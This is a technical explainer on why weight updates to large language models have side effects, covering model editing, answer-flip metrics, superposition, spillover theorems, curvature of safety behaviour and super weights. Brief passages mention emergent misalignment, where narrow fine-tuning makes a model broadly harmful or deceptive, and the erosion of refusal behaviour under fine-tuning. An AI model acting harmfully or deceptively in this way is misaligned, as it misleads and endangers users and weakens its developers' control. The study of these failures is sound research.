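# Overfitting and the side effects of weight updates in very large language models

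## Basic ideas about weight updates, side effects and overfitting

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that turn the text so far into a probability for every possible next token. Current models have billions of weights, and training adjusts them. A weight update is any change to these numbers, whether it comes from one training step, a whole training run or a direct edit. A side effect is a change in the model's behaviour that the developers did not set out to make. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a mostly harmless case, in which a reward that the company applied only to ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality led the model to mention goblins in other conversations too. Other weight updates have left models unable to write coherent sentences.

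It is still unclear whether side effects are chaotic or follow a structure that someone could learn and use to predict them. It is also unclear whether larger models are more or less prone to them than small ones.

### How training changes the weights

Training uses a number called the loss to measure how badly the model is doing. In text prediction, if the model gives probability $p$ to the token that comes next, the loss at that position is $-\log p$. The loss is 0 when $p = 1$, about 0.7 when $p = 0.5$, and about 4.6 when $p = 0.01$.

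A gradient step lowers the loss a little. For every weight, the training program calculates a slope, meaning how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly, and then moves the weight a small distance the other way:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the list of all the weights, $\nabla L$ is the list of slopes, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. A weight of 0.500 with a slope of 2 and a learning rate of 0.001 becomes 0.498. Common methods rescale the slopes first, but the idea is the same. The slopes are computed only from the current small batch of examples, and the formula has no term for the model's other abilities.

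Developers repeat this step in stages. The first and longest is pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large collection. Fine-tuning comes afterwards and uses far less data. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers, with the same loss as in pre-training. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a person or a program scores them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers save copies of the model along the way, called checkpoints.

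All of this training changes the same set of weights, and nobody assigns some of them to French and others to arithmetic. Pre-training mixes every subject together, and a weight that helps with word order or counting lowers the loss on many kinds of text, so training adjusts it for all of them. Some large models use only part of their weights for each token, but those parts also serve many subjects. An update for one purpose therefore changes weights that other abilities rely on.

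### Three things called a butterfly effect

The phrase "butterfly effect" comes from weather research. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz fed slightly rounded starting values into a simulation and got quite different weather. For neural networks, the phrase now refers to three situations that share little besides a small cause and a large result.

One side effect of a weight update is damage to a finished model. A model edit is a direct, calculated change to a few weight matrices, which should alter one fact and leave the rest alone. In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) inserted the fact that Elon Musk had bought Twitter into GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. Afterwards, GPT-J produced meaningless text.

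People also use the phrase when fine-tuning a model on one kind of example changes its behaviour in unrelated conversations. The goblins are one case, and another is emergent misalignment, in which a model becomes broadly harmful or deceptive after training on a narrow set of bad examples.

The remaining use refers to two training runs that start almost identically but end in different models. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) found in *The Butterfly Effect* that changing a single weight early in training was enough to cause this.

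Only these diverging runs raise the question of chaos in the mathematical sense. Chaos needs a fixed rule that is applied repeatedly to its own output, so that a small difference grows from one round to the next. Training has that form, since each step starts from the weights that the previous step left behind. The simplest picture of chaos predicts that the distance between the weights would grow exponentially, but in these experiments it did not. GPT-J was ruined by a single edit, with no further training in which a difference could grow, and the same edit to a fresh copy should do the same damage. Narrow fine-tuning does take many steps, but people are surprised by how far its effects spread, and the effects of two nearly identical runs might well spread equally far in the same direction.

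A side effect can be very large without being random. Researchers can test whether it is random by repeating the run and varying something that should not matter, such as the order of the training examples. If the same behaviours change again, the effect has a regular cause, however odd, and might be predictable. If different behaviours change each time, perhaps only the average amount of damage can be predicted.

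### Two kinds of overfitting

A model overfits when it fits its training examples in ways that do not carry over to new ones, like a student who memorizes last year's exam answers and then does badly on this year's exam. Developers check for overfitting by keeping some examples out of training. If the model is overfitting, its loss keeps falling on the training examples but stalls or rises on the held-out ones.

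In reinforcement learning, a model is often trained on a proxy reward, a measurable score that stands in for what the developers want. The model overfits to this objective when the score keeps rising while the quality behind it stalls or falls. This is unrelated to memorising. Suppose a call centre pays its staff by the number of calls they finish in an hour. Calls get shorter, and some callers hang up with their problem unsolved. The count is accurate and would be just as high with next week's callers, but it is no longer a good measure of the service. Similarly, new test questions will not expose overfitting to the objective if the same proxy scores them, so someone has to judge the quality by other means.

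Either kind of overfitting can occur without side effects. A model could memorise a few hundred medical questions, learn nothing that helps it answer new ones, and behave exactly as before on everything else. A model trained to write summaries with a reward that favours length could learn to pad them without any change in its arithmetic.

A training run that teaches a model something real can still change its answers to unrelated questions. In *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, with one pass over 256 medical exam questions. Its score on medical questions rose by 1.17 percentage points. On four tests of science, common sense and arithmetic that were not part of the training, 3.56 per cent of its answers went from right to wrong and 3.61 per cent went from wrong to right. The improvements on these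 tests are also side effects, because the training did not aim at them.

### Measuring what changed

The average score on those four tests changed by 0.05 points. Anyone who looked only at that average would have concluded that nothing had happened, so the choice of measure matters in this field.

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes capability metrics, which measure one model by itself, from distance metrics, which compare two models. Benchmark accuracy, the percentage of correct answers on a fixed set of questions, is a capability metric. So is perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the average loss per token on some sample of text. Lower perplexity is better, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10.

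Perplexity works well for detecting severe damage to a model. When Yang and colleagues edited the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2-XL, one edit left it with a perplexity of 68 and an accuracy of 71 per cent on a test of physical common sense. Another edit raised perplexity to 6,275 and lowered accuracy to 55 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing on two-option questions. Perplexity is less good at detecting subtler changes, because it is an average and gains on some tokens can hide losses on others. Dutta and colleagues added random noise to the log-probabilities of a Llama 2 model. Perplexity stayed at 5.70 throughout, while the share of tokens in a test text that the model predicted correctly fell from 61.3 to 21.5 per cent.

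Accuracy has the same weakness. For example, a model could answer 56 of 100 questions correctly both before and after a weight update.

| | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 48 | 8 | 56 |
| Wrong before | 8 | 36 | 44 |
| Total | 56 | 44 | 100 |

Sixteen answers have flipped, but accuracy has not changed. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) uses a table of this kind to prove that accuracy cannot guarantee stable answers. The change in accuracy is the wrong-to-right share minus the right-to-wrong share, so equal scores show only that the two shares are equal, whatever their size. With 56 answers right before and after, the number of flips could be as low as 0 or as high as 88.

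Real cases look much like the invented one. Dutta and colleagues rounded the weights of Llama2-13b from 16 bits each to 4. Its score on a broad multiple-choice test fell by 0.30 points from 55.21 per cent, but 9.22 per cent of its answers flipped, with about 4.8 per cent going from right to wrong and 4.5 per cent from wrong to right. The two shares are close, even though a right answer to a four-option question can go wrong in three ways and a wrong one can come right in only one, because models tend to be less sure of their wrong answers. In the chat version of the same model, the most probable option led the second by an average of 0.72 in probability when the answer was right and 0.44 when it was wrong. The same rounding method changed 6.1 per cent of the right answers and 14.4 per cent of the wrong ones, and somewhat more than a third of changed wrong answers typically land on the correct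 option.

Studies report flips under several names and divide by different totals. In the example above, the share of flips is 16 per cent. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, count "negative flips", answers that an old version got right and a new one gets wrong, and divide them by the number that were right before. In the example, that gives 8 out of 56, or 14 per cent. Cho and colleagues report the complement, which they call retention and which here is 48 out of 56, or 86 per cent. One of Sheng and Lu's negative flips is on a question about the loudest animal on Earth. Qwen2.5 gave the answer on the marking sheet, blue whale, and Qwen3 answered howler monkey. Those two versions differ by far more than one weight update.

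Guessing complicates all of these counts. If two models guess at random on two-option questions, 25 per cent of answers will go from right to wrong, though neither model knew any of them. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, correct for this by assuming that a model either knows an answer or picks at random. On 100 four-option questions with 44 wrong, about 15 of the 56 right answers should then be lucky guesses, and 44 per cent of those, between six and seven, should turn wrong when the model guesses again. That would account for most of the eight losses in the table. The correction probably removes too many losses when the update is slight, because it treats the guesses before and after as independent, and a model that has barely changed will repeat many of its old guesses. The losses that remain after the correction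 are a measure of forgetting, which here means the loss, as shown by a test, of an ability the model had before fine-tuning. The knowledge may still be in the weights. For example, a model fine-tuned for programming can put the name of a president inside lines of code, where the marking program fails to find it.

KL divergence needs no correct answers at all. It compares the probabilities for the next token before the update, $p$, with those after it, $q$:

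$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_v p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

The sum runs over every possible token $v$, and researchers average the result over many positions in a text. The KL divergence is 0 if no probabilities have changed. It registers shifts too small to alter any answer, so it is a poor measure of how many answers have changed. If the probabilities of two candidate tokens go from 60 and 40 per cent to 40 and 60, the KL divergence is 0.08 and the model's first choice changes. If they go from 95 and 5 to 75 and 25, it is 0.14 and the first choice does not change.

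In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) examined how KL divergence relates to flips across 802 altered copies of 19 open models. The study counts any change in the most probable token as a flip, whether or not the token is correct. For small alterations, flips grow roughly with the square root of KL divergence, so halving the divergence removes only about 30 per cent of them. Depending on the model and the text, a divergence of 0.01 corresponds to anything from about 1.3 to 5.7 per cent of tokens flipping, partly because a few tokens account for most of the divergence in some texts, such as worked mathematics problems. KL figures from different texts are therefore hard to compare. Total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities, is a better guide to flips because its average over a text is close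 to the flip rate.

### The kinds of evidence

Mathematics can explain why a local update has effects elsewhere, under assumptions that real models meet only roughly. Experiments that alter a trained model and compare it with an unaltered copy establish cause, because nothing else differs between the two, though many of the alterations are unlike ordinary training. Disturbing a training run is the direct test for chaos, but the expense mostly limits it to small models. Fine-tuning experiments show how large side effects are under realistic recipes, but only for the models and tests that researchers chose. Reports from deployed systems confirm that side effects occur at full scale, but outsiders can rarely reproduce the findings. Prediction tests can show whether side effects have a learnable structure, by checking whether forecasts beat a simple guess on new cases.

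## Mathematical explanations of why a local update spreads

Calculus gives how much a single small gradient step affects inputs outside the training batch. Predicting the effects of longer training requires further assumptions, and theories of side effects differ mainly in those assumptions.

### One step and its effect on another input

Take a model whose output is a single number, $f(x)$, and train it for one step on an input $u$ with target $y$, using the squared loss $\tfrac12(f(u)-y)^2$. Write $\nabla f(u)$ for the gradient of the output, the list of how fast $f(u)$ rises as each weight goes up. By the chain rule the slope of the loss is $(f(u)-y)\,\nabla f(u)$, so a step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weights by

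$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,(y-f(u))\,\nabla f(u)$$

The output on some other input $o$ then changes by about the slope of each weight times the distance that the weight moved, added up over all the weights. That sum is the inner product of $\nabla f(o)$ and $\Delta\theta$:

$$\Delta f(o) \approx \eta\,(y-f(u))\;\nabla f(o)\cdot\nabla f(u)$$

So the side effect is the step size times the error on the trained input times the overlap between the two gradients. The formula has no term for whether a person would call the two inputs related.

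Suppose a model has only two weights, and the gradients of its output for three inputs are $a = (1, 0)$, $b = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $c = (0, 1)$, each of length 1. An update that raises the output on $a$ by 1 moves the weights by $(1, 0)$. The same update raises the output on $b$ by 0.6 and does not change the output on $c$.

| Input trained to rise by 1 | Change on a | Change on b | Change on c |
|---|---|---|---|
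| a | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| b | 0.6 | 1 | 0.8 |
| c | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |

Moving the weights by $(1, -0.75)$ instead would raise $a$ by 1 without changing $b$, but it would lower $c$ by 0.75. A model with billions of weights can be updated in ways that protect a great many inputs at once, but someone has to list those inputs first. Plain gradient descent on $a$ does not search for such an update.

Language models use a logarithmic loss instead of a squared one. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, derives the corresponding formula for the change in log-probabilities on input $o$ after one step on input $u$:

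$$\Delta \log p(o) \approx -\eta\, \mathcal{A}(o)\,\mathcal{K}(o,u)\,\mathcal{G}(u)$$

$\mathcal{G}$ is the error, the predicted probabilities minus the target (1 for the right token, 0 for the rest). If the model gives the right token a probability of 0.5, the size of the error on that token is 0.5. At a probability of 0.99 it is 0.01, and the step hardly changes the model's predictions, on the target or elsewhere. $\mathcal{K}$ holds the gradient overlaps, one for each pair of possible tokens. $\mathcal{A}$ subtracts a weighted average, because the probabilities must still add up to 1, so raising one token's probability must lower others.

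The formula leaves out a term that grows with the square of the learning rate. Ren argues that this term is negligible over one or a few steps, but concedes that such terms can matter in the long run. To follow whole training runs, the thesis mostly relies on the further assumption that the inputs most affected by training on $u$ stay roughly the same throughout. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2025) adds up the one-step effects in this way to study how fine-tuning shifts a language model between possible responses.

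How far an update spreads also depends on the training method. Adam, a widely used method, rescales the slopes so that its first step moves every weight with a non-zero slope by about the same amount. If the gradient for $a$ were $(0.995, 0.1)$, a plain step that raised $a$ by 1 would raise $c$ by 0.1. A first Adam step would move both weights equally and raise $c$ by about 0.91 for each 1 it raised $a$, even though the two inputs are no more alike. An overlap computed from raw gradients can therefore be a poor guide to how an Adam update to one input affects another.

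### Superposition

One explanation for why the gradients of unrelated inputs overlap is that networks don't have enough room to represent every feature separately. Each layer of a network passes a list of numbers, called activations, to the next. Many researchers think of a feature, such as "this text is in French", as a direction in the space of activations. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to each other, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with $n$.

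Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that small networks can store more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. They trained a network to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were usually present together, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Superposition causes interference, which means that when one feature is active, others look slightly active too. Interference does little harm if features are rare, because two are seldom active together and the network can filter out small amounts of noise. Elhage and colleagues cautioned that "it's very unclear what to generalize to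 real networks".

Superposition is a problem for weight updates because there are so many features. Two random directions in 10,000 dimensions have an overlap of about $1/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.01$, positive or negative, so an edit of size 1 along one direction changes the value along another by only about 0.01. But if the space holds a million features, the squared changes of about 0.0001 each add up to about 100, compared with 1 for the intended change.

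The effect on any one text is smaller than that total. A text that involves 100 of those features picks up 100 errors of 0.01 with mixed signs, which typically add up to 0.1. Repeated edits are more of a problem. After 10,000 unrelated edits of size 1, each feature would have moved by about 1, as far as a single edit aimed at it would move it. If the edits all pushed the feature the same way, 100 would be enough to move it that far.

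A cleverer arrangement of the features would not help much. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, use a known bound: among $\nu$ unit vectors in $m$ dimensions, the largest overlap is at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{\nu-m}{m(\nu-1)}}$$

For a million features in 10,000 dimensions, this lower bound is 0.00995, hardly better than random. A feature's squared overlaps with all the others must also sum to at least $\nu/m - 1$ on average, which is 99 here. Liu and colleagues also examined four families of open language models and concluded that they are in strong superposition, with all features represented and overlapping.

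The squared overlap between any two features is inversely proportional to the model's width, so doubling the number of dimensions halves the interference between them. But total interference depends on the ratio of features to dimensions, so a larger model does not necessarily have less of it if it also stores more features. A model that is twice as wide and stores twice as many features has the same total.

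Overlap between activations translates fairly directly into overlap between gradients. For a single weight matrix, an input's gradient is the outer product of the activations entering the matrix and a second list describing how the matrix's output affects the final answer. The inner product of two inputs' gradients is therefore the overlap of their activations times the overlap of their second lists. If either overlap is zero, a gradient update to this matrix on one input has no first-order effect on the other.

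Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, worked this out for model edits. Common editing methods treat a weight matrix $W$ as a lookup table. A fact's subject produces a key $k$, the activations arriving at the matrix, and $Wk$ is the value stored under it. To store a new value $v_e$ under the key $k_e$ while disturbing the old entries as little as possible, the methods solve a least-squares problem. Hu and colleagues put the solution back into the table and found that the value under an unrelated key $k_j$ changes by

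$$\frac{k_e^{\top}C^{-1}k_j}{k_e^{\top}C^{-1}k_e}\,(v_e - Wk_e)$$

Here $C$ is the sum of the products $kk^{\top}$ over the stored keys, and $C^{-1}$ gives less weight to directions that many keys share. The expression is again an error times an overlap. The edit avoids side effects only if the overlap is zero for every other key.

Hu and colleagues then measured the overlaps among 128 facts in eleven models, from the smallest GPT-2 to Llama-2-13B. Most were close to zero, but a few were very large. In the first layers of three GPT-2 models and GPT-J, the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky had an overlap above 0.95, so an edit there that made Mayakovsky a native speaker of French should do the same for Bukovsky. "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1" had an overlap of 1.00 in the first layer of GPT-J. They attribute such cases to related meaning, but the names in each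 pair also end in the same characters, which may matter more than meaning in a first layer.

Overlaps between facts in real models are more lopsided than overlaps between random directions. In 10,000 dimensions, an overlap of even 0.1 is ten times the typical size for random directions and practically never happens by chance. In real models, most facts are safer from an edit than random directions would suggest, but a few overlap almost completely. This suggests that the side effects are structured rather than chaotic, since someone who measured the overlaps could predict which facts an edit puts at risk. Within the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 families, the overlaps also concentrated more tightly around zero as the models got larger.

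### A lower bound on spillover

Model edits are calculated in one step, whereas fine-tuning by gradient descent usually takes many. In *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) prove that the side effects of such fine-tuning have a minimum size under certain conditions. They call these side effects spillover and measure them as half the average squared change in the model's output over a population of inputs that the fine-tuning did not target.

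The proof needs three definitions, all based on gradients at the starting weights. The fine-tuning tangent space is the set of all linear combinations of the output gradients on the fine-tuning examples. With $m$ examples and $k$ outputs, it has $mk$ dimensions, far fewer than the number of weights. The population tangent kernel $K$ is the average of $J_x^{\top}J_x$ over the other population, where the matrix $J_x$ holds the gradients of the outputs on input $x$. For a direction $v$ of length 1, $v^{\top}Kv$ is the average squared change in output on that population per unit of movement along $v$. The tangent-space overlap $\gamma$ sets a minimum for this change, even in the least harmful direction available to fine-tuning. Every direction $v$ of length 1 in the fine-tuning tangent space must satisfy $v^{\top}Kv \ge \gamma^2$.

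Leaving aside a scaling factor, the theorem is

$$\text{spillover} \;\ge\; c\left(\frac{\gamma\,\lVert r_0\rVert}{\sigma_{\max}}\right)^{2}$$

where $\lVert r_0\rVert$ is the size of the initial error on the fine-tuning examples, $\sigma_{\max}$ is the most that their outputs can change per unit of movement, and $c$ is a fixed constant.

In a linear model, every gradient step is a combination of the fine-tuning examples' gradients, so the total weight movement lies in the fine-tuning tangent space. The outputs on those examples change by at most $\sigma_{\max}$ per unit of movement, so the weights must move at least $\lVert r_0\rVert/\sigma_{\max}$ to remove an error of size $\lVert r_0\rVert$. Each unit of movement within that space changes the other population's outputs by a root-mean-square amount of at least $\gamma$. Multiplying this minimum change per unit by the minimum distance and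 squaring the product gives the bound.

In a non-linear model, the gradients change direction as the weights move, so part of the movement leaves the original tangent space and the outputs no longer follow a straight line. Awasthi and colleagues show that both deviations grow with the square of the initial error. If the initial error is small enough, the deviations are too small to cancel the main term, which grows in proportion to that error.

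In the example with two weights, the bound holds with equality. If training uses only $a$, and the other population is half $b$ and half $c$, the tangent space is the line along $(1, 0)$, and $\gamma^2$ is the average of $0.6^2$ and $0^2$, or 0.18. A rise of 1 on $a$ then produces a spillover of 0.09, whether calculated directly or from the bound.

Developers often make updates more cautious by using a low learning rate, stopping early, or penalizing distance from the original weights, but these methods do not necessarily prevent side effects. A lower learning rate mostly means taking more steps to the same place. Stopping halfway raises $a$ by 0.5 and $b$ by 0.3, so the side effect is still 0.6 of the intended one. Even a small move can have a large side effect. If all three gradients were 100 times longer, the weights would have to move only 0.01 to raise $a$ by 1, and $b$ would still rise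 by 0.6. The relative size of the side effect depends on the direction of the move, which a penalty on distance does not necessarily change.

The theorem covers plain gradient descent on the examples, so it doesn't prove that every possible update must have side effects. An update in a different direction could do better, like the one that moved the weights by $(1, -0.75)$ to spare $b$. Awasthi and colleagues accept this and suggest methods that control the direction of the update.

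The theorem also has narrower limits. It assumes squared loss, which language models don't train on, and it assumes that fine-tuning fits its examples completely while the weights stay close to where they started. It is also mainly useful for a handful of examples, because $\gamma$ depends on the least harmful direction in the tangent space, and each new example adds directions. In the two-weight model, suppose the other population is $b$ alone, and fine-tuning on $a$ and $c$ together raises $a$ by 1 and keeps $c$ fixed. The weights move by $(1, 0)$ and $b$ rises by 0.6, just as before. The tangent space is now the whole plane, which includes a direction, $(0.8, -0.6)$, that does not affect $b$. So $\gamma$ is 0 and the bound is uninformative, even though the side effect has not changed.

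The paper's experiments use three small models: linear regression, a two-layer network, and a single attention layer with a small network on top. Awasthi and colleagues trained each on two artificial populations, then changed the targets for a few examples from the first and measured the spillover, meaning the change in the model's output on the second. They varied how many of six underlying directions the populations shared. With 32 examples, spillover rose from about 0.003 with no shared directions to 0.156 with all six in the linear model, and from 0.006 to 0.149 in the attention model. A penalty on weight movement substantially reduced how far the weights moved, but spillover stayed large where the overlap was large.

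Another of their tests is less convincing. They stretched the second population so that its inputs lay further from the fine-tuning examples, and spillover increased. They take this as evidence that the effects aren't limited to nearby inputs. But in a linear model, larger inputs make every change in output larger, so some of that increase comes simply from the size of the inputs.

Awasthi and colleagues suggest that their theorem may explain emergent misalignment, and also a case in which training on old-fashioned bird names led a model to answer other questions as if it were the 19th century. They add that this needs a more detailed study of real language models. Even then, the theorem would not explain the oddest part, which is why the model takes on a coherent new persona. The theorem gives a minimum for the average squared change in output, and scattered tiny, meaningless changes could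 reach that minimum as easily as a new persona could.

### Curvature and sharp directions

So far a side effect has meant any change in output. If the concern is damage, the relevant quantity is the loss on the other task. For a small update $\Delta\theta$ it changes by about

$$\Delta L \approx g\cdot\Delta\theta + \tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^{\top}H\,\Delta\theta$$

where $g$ is the slope of that loss and $H$ is its curvature, a matrix that describes how the slope itself changes as the weights move. If the model is already as good at the task as small changes can make it, $g$ is zero and only the second term is left: half the update, times the curvature, times the update.

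The curvature of the loss varies greatly with direction. If it is 1,000 in one direction and 0.001 in another, a move of 0.1 along the first raises the loss by $\tfrac12 \times 1000 \times 0.1^2 = 5$, while a move of 10 along the second raises it by 0.05. The second update is a hundred times longer but does a hundredth of the damage, so the distance between two sets of weights predicts damage poorly unless the direction is also known.

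*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applies this to safety behaviour, such as refusing dangerous requests. It measures the damage by how much less probable the ideal responses become. If the original model is optimal, this equals the KL divergence between the old and new models on the relevant prompts, and the curvature matrix is the Fisher information matrix, which gives the average squared change in log-probability for a move in any direction. This matrix plays much the same role as the population tangent kernel. KL divergence grows with the square of the update's length, and Felicio found that the number of changes to the most probable token grew roughly with the square root of KL divergence. Along any one direction, the number of these changes should therefore grow roughly in proportion to the update's length.

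Earlier studies suggest that safety behaviour depends on a few sharp directions among many flat ones. Springer and colleagues first calculate the expected increase in loss from a random update. It is the square of the update's length, times the sum of the curvatures over all directions, divided by twice the number of weights. With a billion weights, 100 directions of curvature 1,000 and all the others flat, a random update of length 0.1 would raise the loss by 0.0000005. An update of the same length along a sharp direction would raise it by 5, ten million times as much. Fine-tuning on harmless data weakens safety behaviour in practice, so its updates cannot be random in this sense.

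In their explanation, an update can begin at right angles to the sharp directions and then turn towards them. For example, a model might have one flat weight $u$ and one sharp weight $s$, both starting at 0, and a fine-tuning loss of $-u - 0.1us$. The slope for $s$ is $-0.1u$, which is zero at the start, so only $u$ moves at first. As $u$ grows, $s$ begins to move too. After training for a time $t$, $u$ is about $t$ and $s$ is about $0.05t^2$. If the safety loss has a curvature of 1,000 along $s$, it rises by about $1.25t^4$, which is 0.0001 at $t = 0.1$ and 1.25 at $t = 1$.

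Springer and colleagues prove a general version. If the sharp directions have a curvature of at least $\lambda$, and the fine-tuning loss bends the path towards them with strength $\kappa$, the damage early in training grows at least in proportion to $\lambda\kappa^2t^4$, where $t$ is training time. At that rate, doubling the training time would multiply the damage by sixteen. The failure would look sudden even though nothing abrupt had happened, and a check of the first few gradients would miss it.

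The proof is conditional, although the paper describes the fragility of safety behaviour as intrinsic to gradient descent. It assumes that safety is concentrated in a few directions, that the fine-tuning path starts at a right angle to them, and that the path then bends. Researchers still have to measure how much it bends when a developer fine-tunes a model on, say, mathematics problems. The proof also treats the original model as optimal for each safety skill, which Springer and colleagues call an idealisation that weaker conditions can replace. A model that falls short of the optimum has a first-order term too, and fine-tuning may then either improve or damage its safety.

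This account and the spillover theorem make different assumptions. Awasthi and colleagues assume that the update overlaps with the sensitive directions from the first step, while Springer and colleagues assume that the overlap is absent at first and develops later. Both could be right about different tasks. Measuring the overlap at the first step and again later in training would show which mechanism is at work in a given case.

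### Fragile directions in the activations

Another theory looks for weak points in the activations. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, a paper mainly about testing methods of model editing, start from the fact that a layer's activations vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. They collect the activations for $n$ inputs, subtract the average, and use a standard decomposition to find the principal directions. Each has a singular value $\sigma_k$, and the typical size of the activations along it is $\sigma_k/\sqrt{n}$. If an edit shifts the activations by $c_k$ along that direction, the relative change is

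$$R_k = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,|c_k|}{\sigma_k}$$

A shift of 0.1 is a 1 per cent change in a direction where the activations are typically about 10, but a hundred times the normal signal in a direction where they are typically about 0.001. The paper's theorem is just that, for shifts of equal size, the relative change is largest where $\sigma_k$ is smallest.

The argument depends on three assumptions: the singular values are very uneven, with a tail of very weak directions; each edit is small enough for a first-order approximation; and the principal directions stay roughly fixed as edits accumulate. If successive edits also change the weights in the same direction, the relative change grows in proportion to the number of edits, whereas with random signs it would grow only with its square root.

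The evidence for the first assumption is mixed. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 4,096 dimensions per layer, the largest singular value was between 4 million and 128 million times the smallest in the seven layers that Ren and colleagues list. However, 32-bit floating-point arithmetic is accurate to about one part in 17 million, so if they used it, the smallest values in five of those layers could be rounding error. By their measure, the activations effectively used 75 to 80 per cent of the dimensions in the first five of the seven layers, which is not much of a collapse, but only 25 per cent in the last. They also found that a single edit often pushed $R_k$ above 1 in many directions, so the argument does not depend on the very weakest directions.

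The third assumption fails for the weak directions, where it matters most. Ren and colleagues' own measurements show that these directions drift rapidly as edits accumulate, while the strong ones are more stable. They argue that the drift should only make the problem worse. They may be right, but the drift also means that the proportional growth describes an idealised case.

A large relative change doesn't necessarily harm the model, because disturbing a weak direction has no effect if later layers don't use it. Ren and colleagues acknowledge this gap between relative change and harm, and offer correlations as evidence of a link. For ROME, a widely studied editing method, larger relative changes went with lower scores on all four measures of editing quality, including how well unrelated answers were preserved (rank correlation −0.91). For AlphaEdit, a more recent method, none of the four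 correlations was statistically significant. Both the relative change and the loss of quality tend to increase with the number of edits, so they could be correlated without one causing the other. Ren and colleagues call the theory a falsifiable hypothesis.

The curvature account could also predict damage in different places. A weak direction in the activations is dangerous only if the loss curves sharply along it, and $R_k$ does not measure the loss. An experiment could settle this by adding equal-sized shifts along weak and strong directions and comparing the damage.

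### What the theories predict for real models

If the first-order formula holds, side effects should fall mostly on inputs whose gradients overlap with those of the training examples, and the same inputs should change when someone repeats the training with the examples in another order. A researcher could in principle calculate the overlaps before training and identify the inputs at risk. Restricting the direction of an update should also protect other abilities better than restricting its length.

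The formulas are also smooth, so for a finished model, a slightly different small update should have slightly different side effects. A collapse like that of GPT-J after a single edit therefore suggests that the update was large or in a very sharp direction. A whole training run can still be chaotic, because thousands of smooth steps can magnify a small difference. Theories that treat the gradients as nearly fixed assume that this doesn't happen.

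The main open question is whether the conditions these explanations assume hold in practice. Fine-tuning a large language model can involve thousands of examples, a logarithmic loss and a method such as Adam, and the spillover theorem covers none of these. The fourth-power law needs a measured value for how much the path bends. Superposition has better support from real models, but it explains why interference occurs much better than it explains why a particular update produces a particular change in behaviour.

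## Experiments that alter the weights of a finished model

Researchers can test some of these ideas by directly changing the weights of a finished model. The results seem to conflict. Dutta and colleagues rounded every weight of Llama2-13b to 4 bits and its test score barely fell, but deleting a single weight can ruin a model of similar size.

### Super weights

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, set one weight of Llama-7B to zero. The model's perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.67 to 1,211, and its average accuracy on seven tests fell from 70.1 to 35.1 per cent. When they kept that weight and instead removed the 7,000 largest of the other weights, average accuracy fell by less than a point. They call such weights super weights. Most of the models they examined have three or fewer, and Phi-3-mini has the most, with six.

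Every layer of these models contains a small network, the MLP, that processes each token's activations separately. All the super weights that Yu and colleagues list are in the last matrix of an MLP, usually in an early layer. In Llama-7B, one of the activations entering this matrix is unusually large, and the super weight turns it into an enormous one. The model adds each layer's output to a running total that all later layers take as input, so this activation stays the same size through the remaining layers, whatever the prompt.

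Without the super weight, this activation shrinks by 75 per cent, and the model gives much more probability to punctuation and common words. For the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4 per cent. The altered model's most likely next word was "the", at 9.0 per cent.

The enormous activation is only part of the explanation. When Yu and colleagues deleted the super weight but restored the activation, average accuracy recovered to about 50 per cent. That average may be too high, because the reported scores on two of the seven tests match the original model's to two decimal places, which could be a copying error. On a test that involves predicting the last word of a passage, accuracy rose only from 0.5 to 12.8 per cent, compared with 73.5 per cent in the original model.

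The chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B have their super weights in the same places as the pre-trained versions, so pre-training probably creates them. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks called experts, have a similar weakness. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing a very small number of experts significantly reduces quality, particularly in mathematical reasoning.

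Weights that are essential to a model are not necessarily good ones to train. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) reports that training only the super weights, while freezing everything else, was unsuccessful. It uses a much looser definition of super weights, which admits up to 8,192 of them.

### Rounding, random noise and the worst direction

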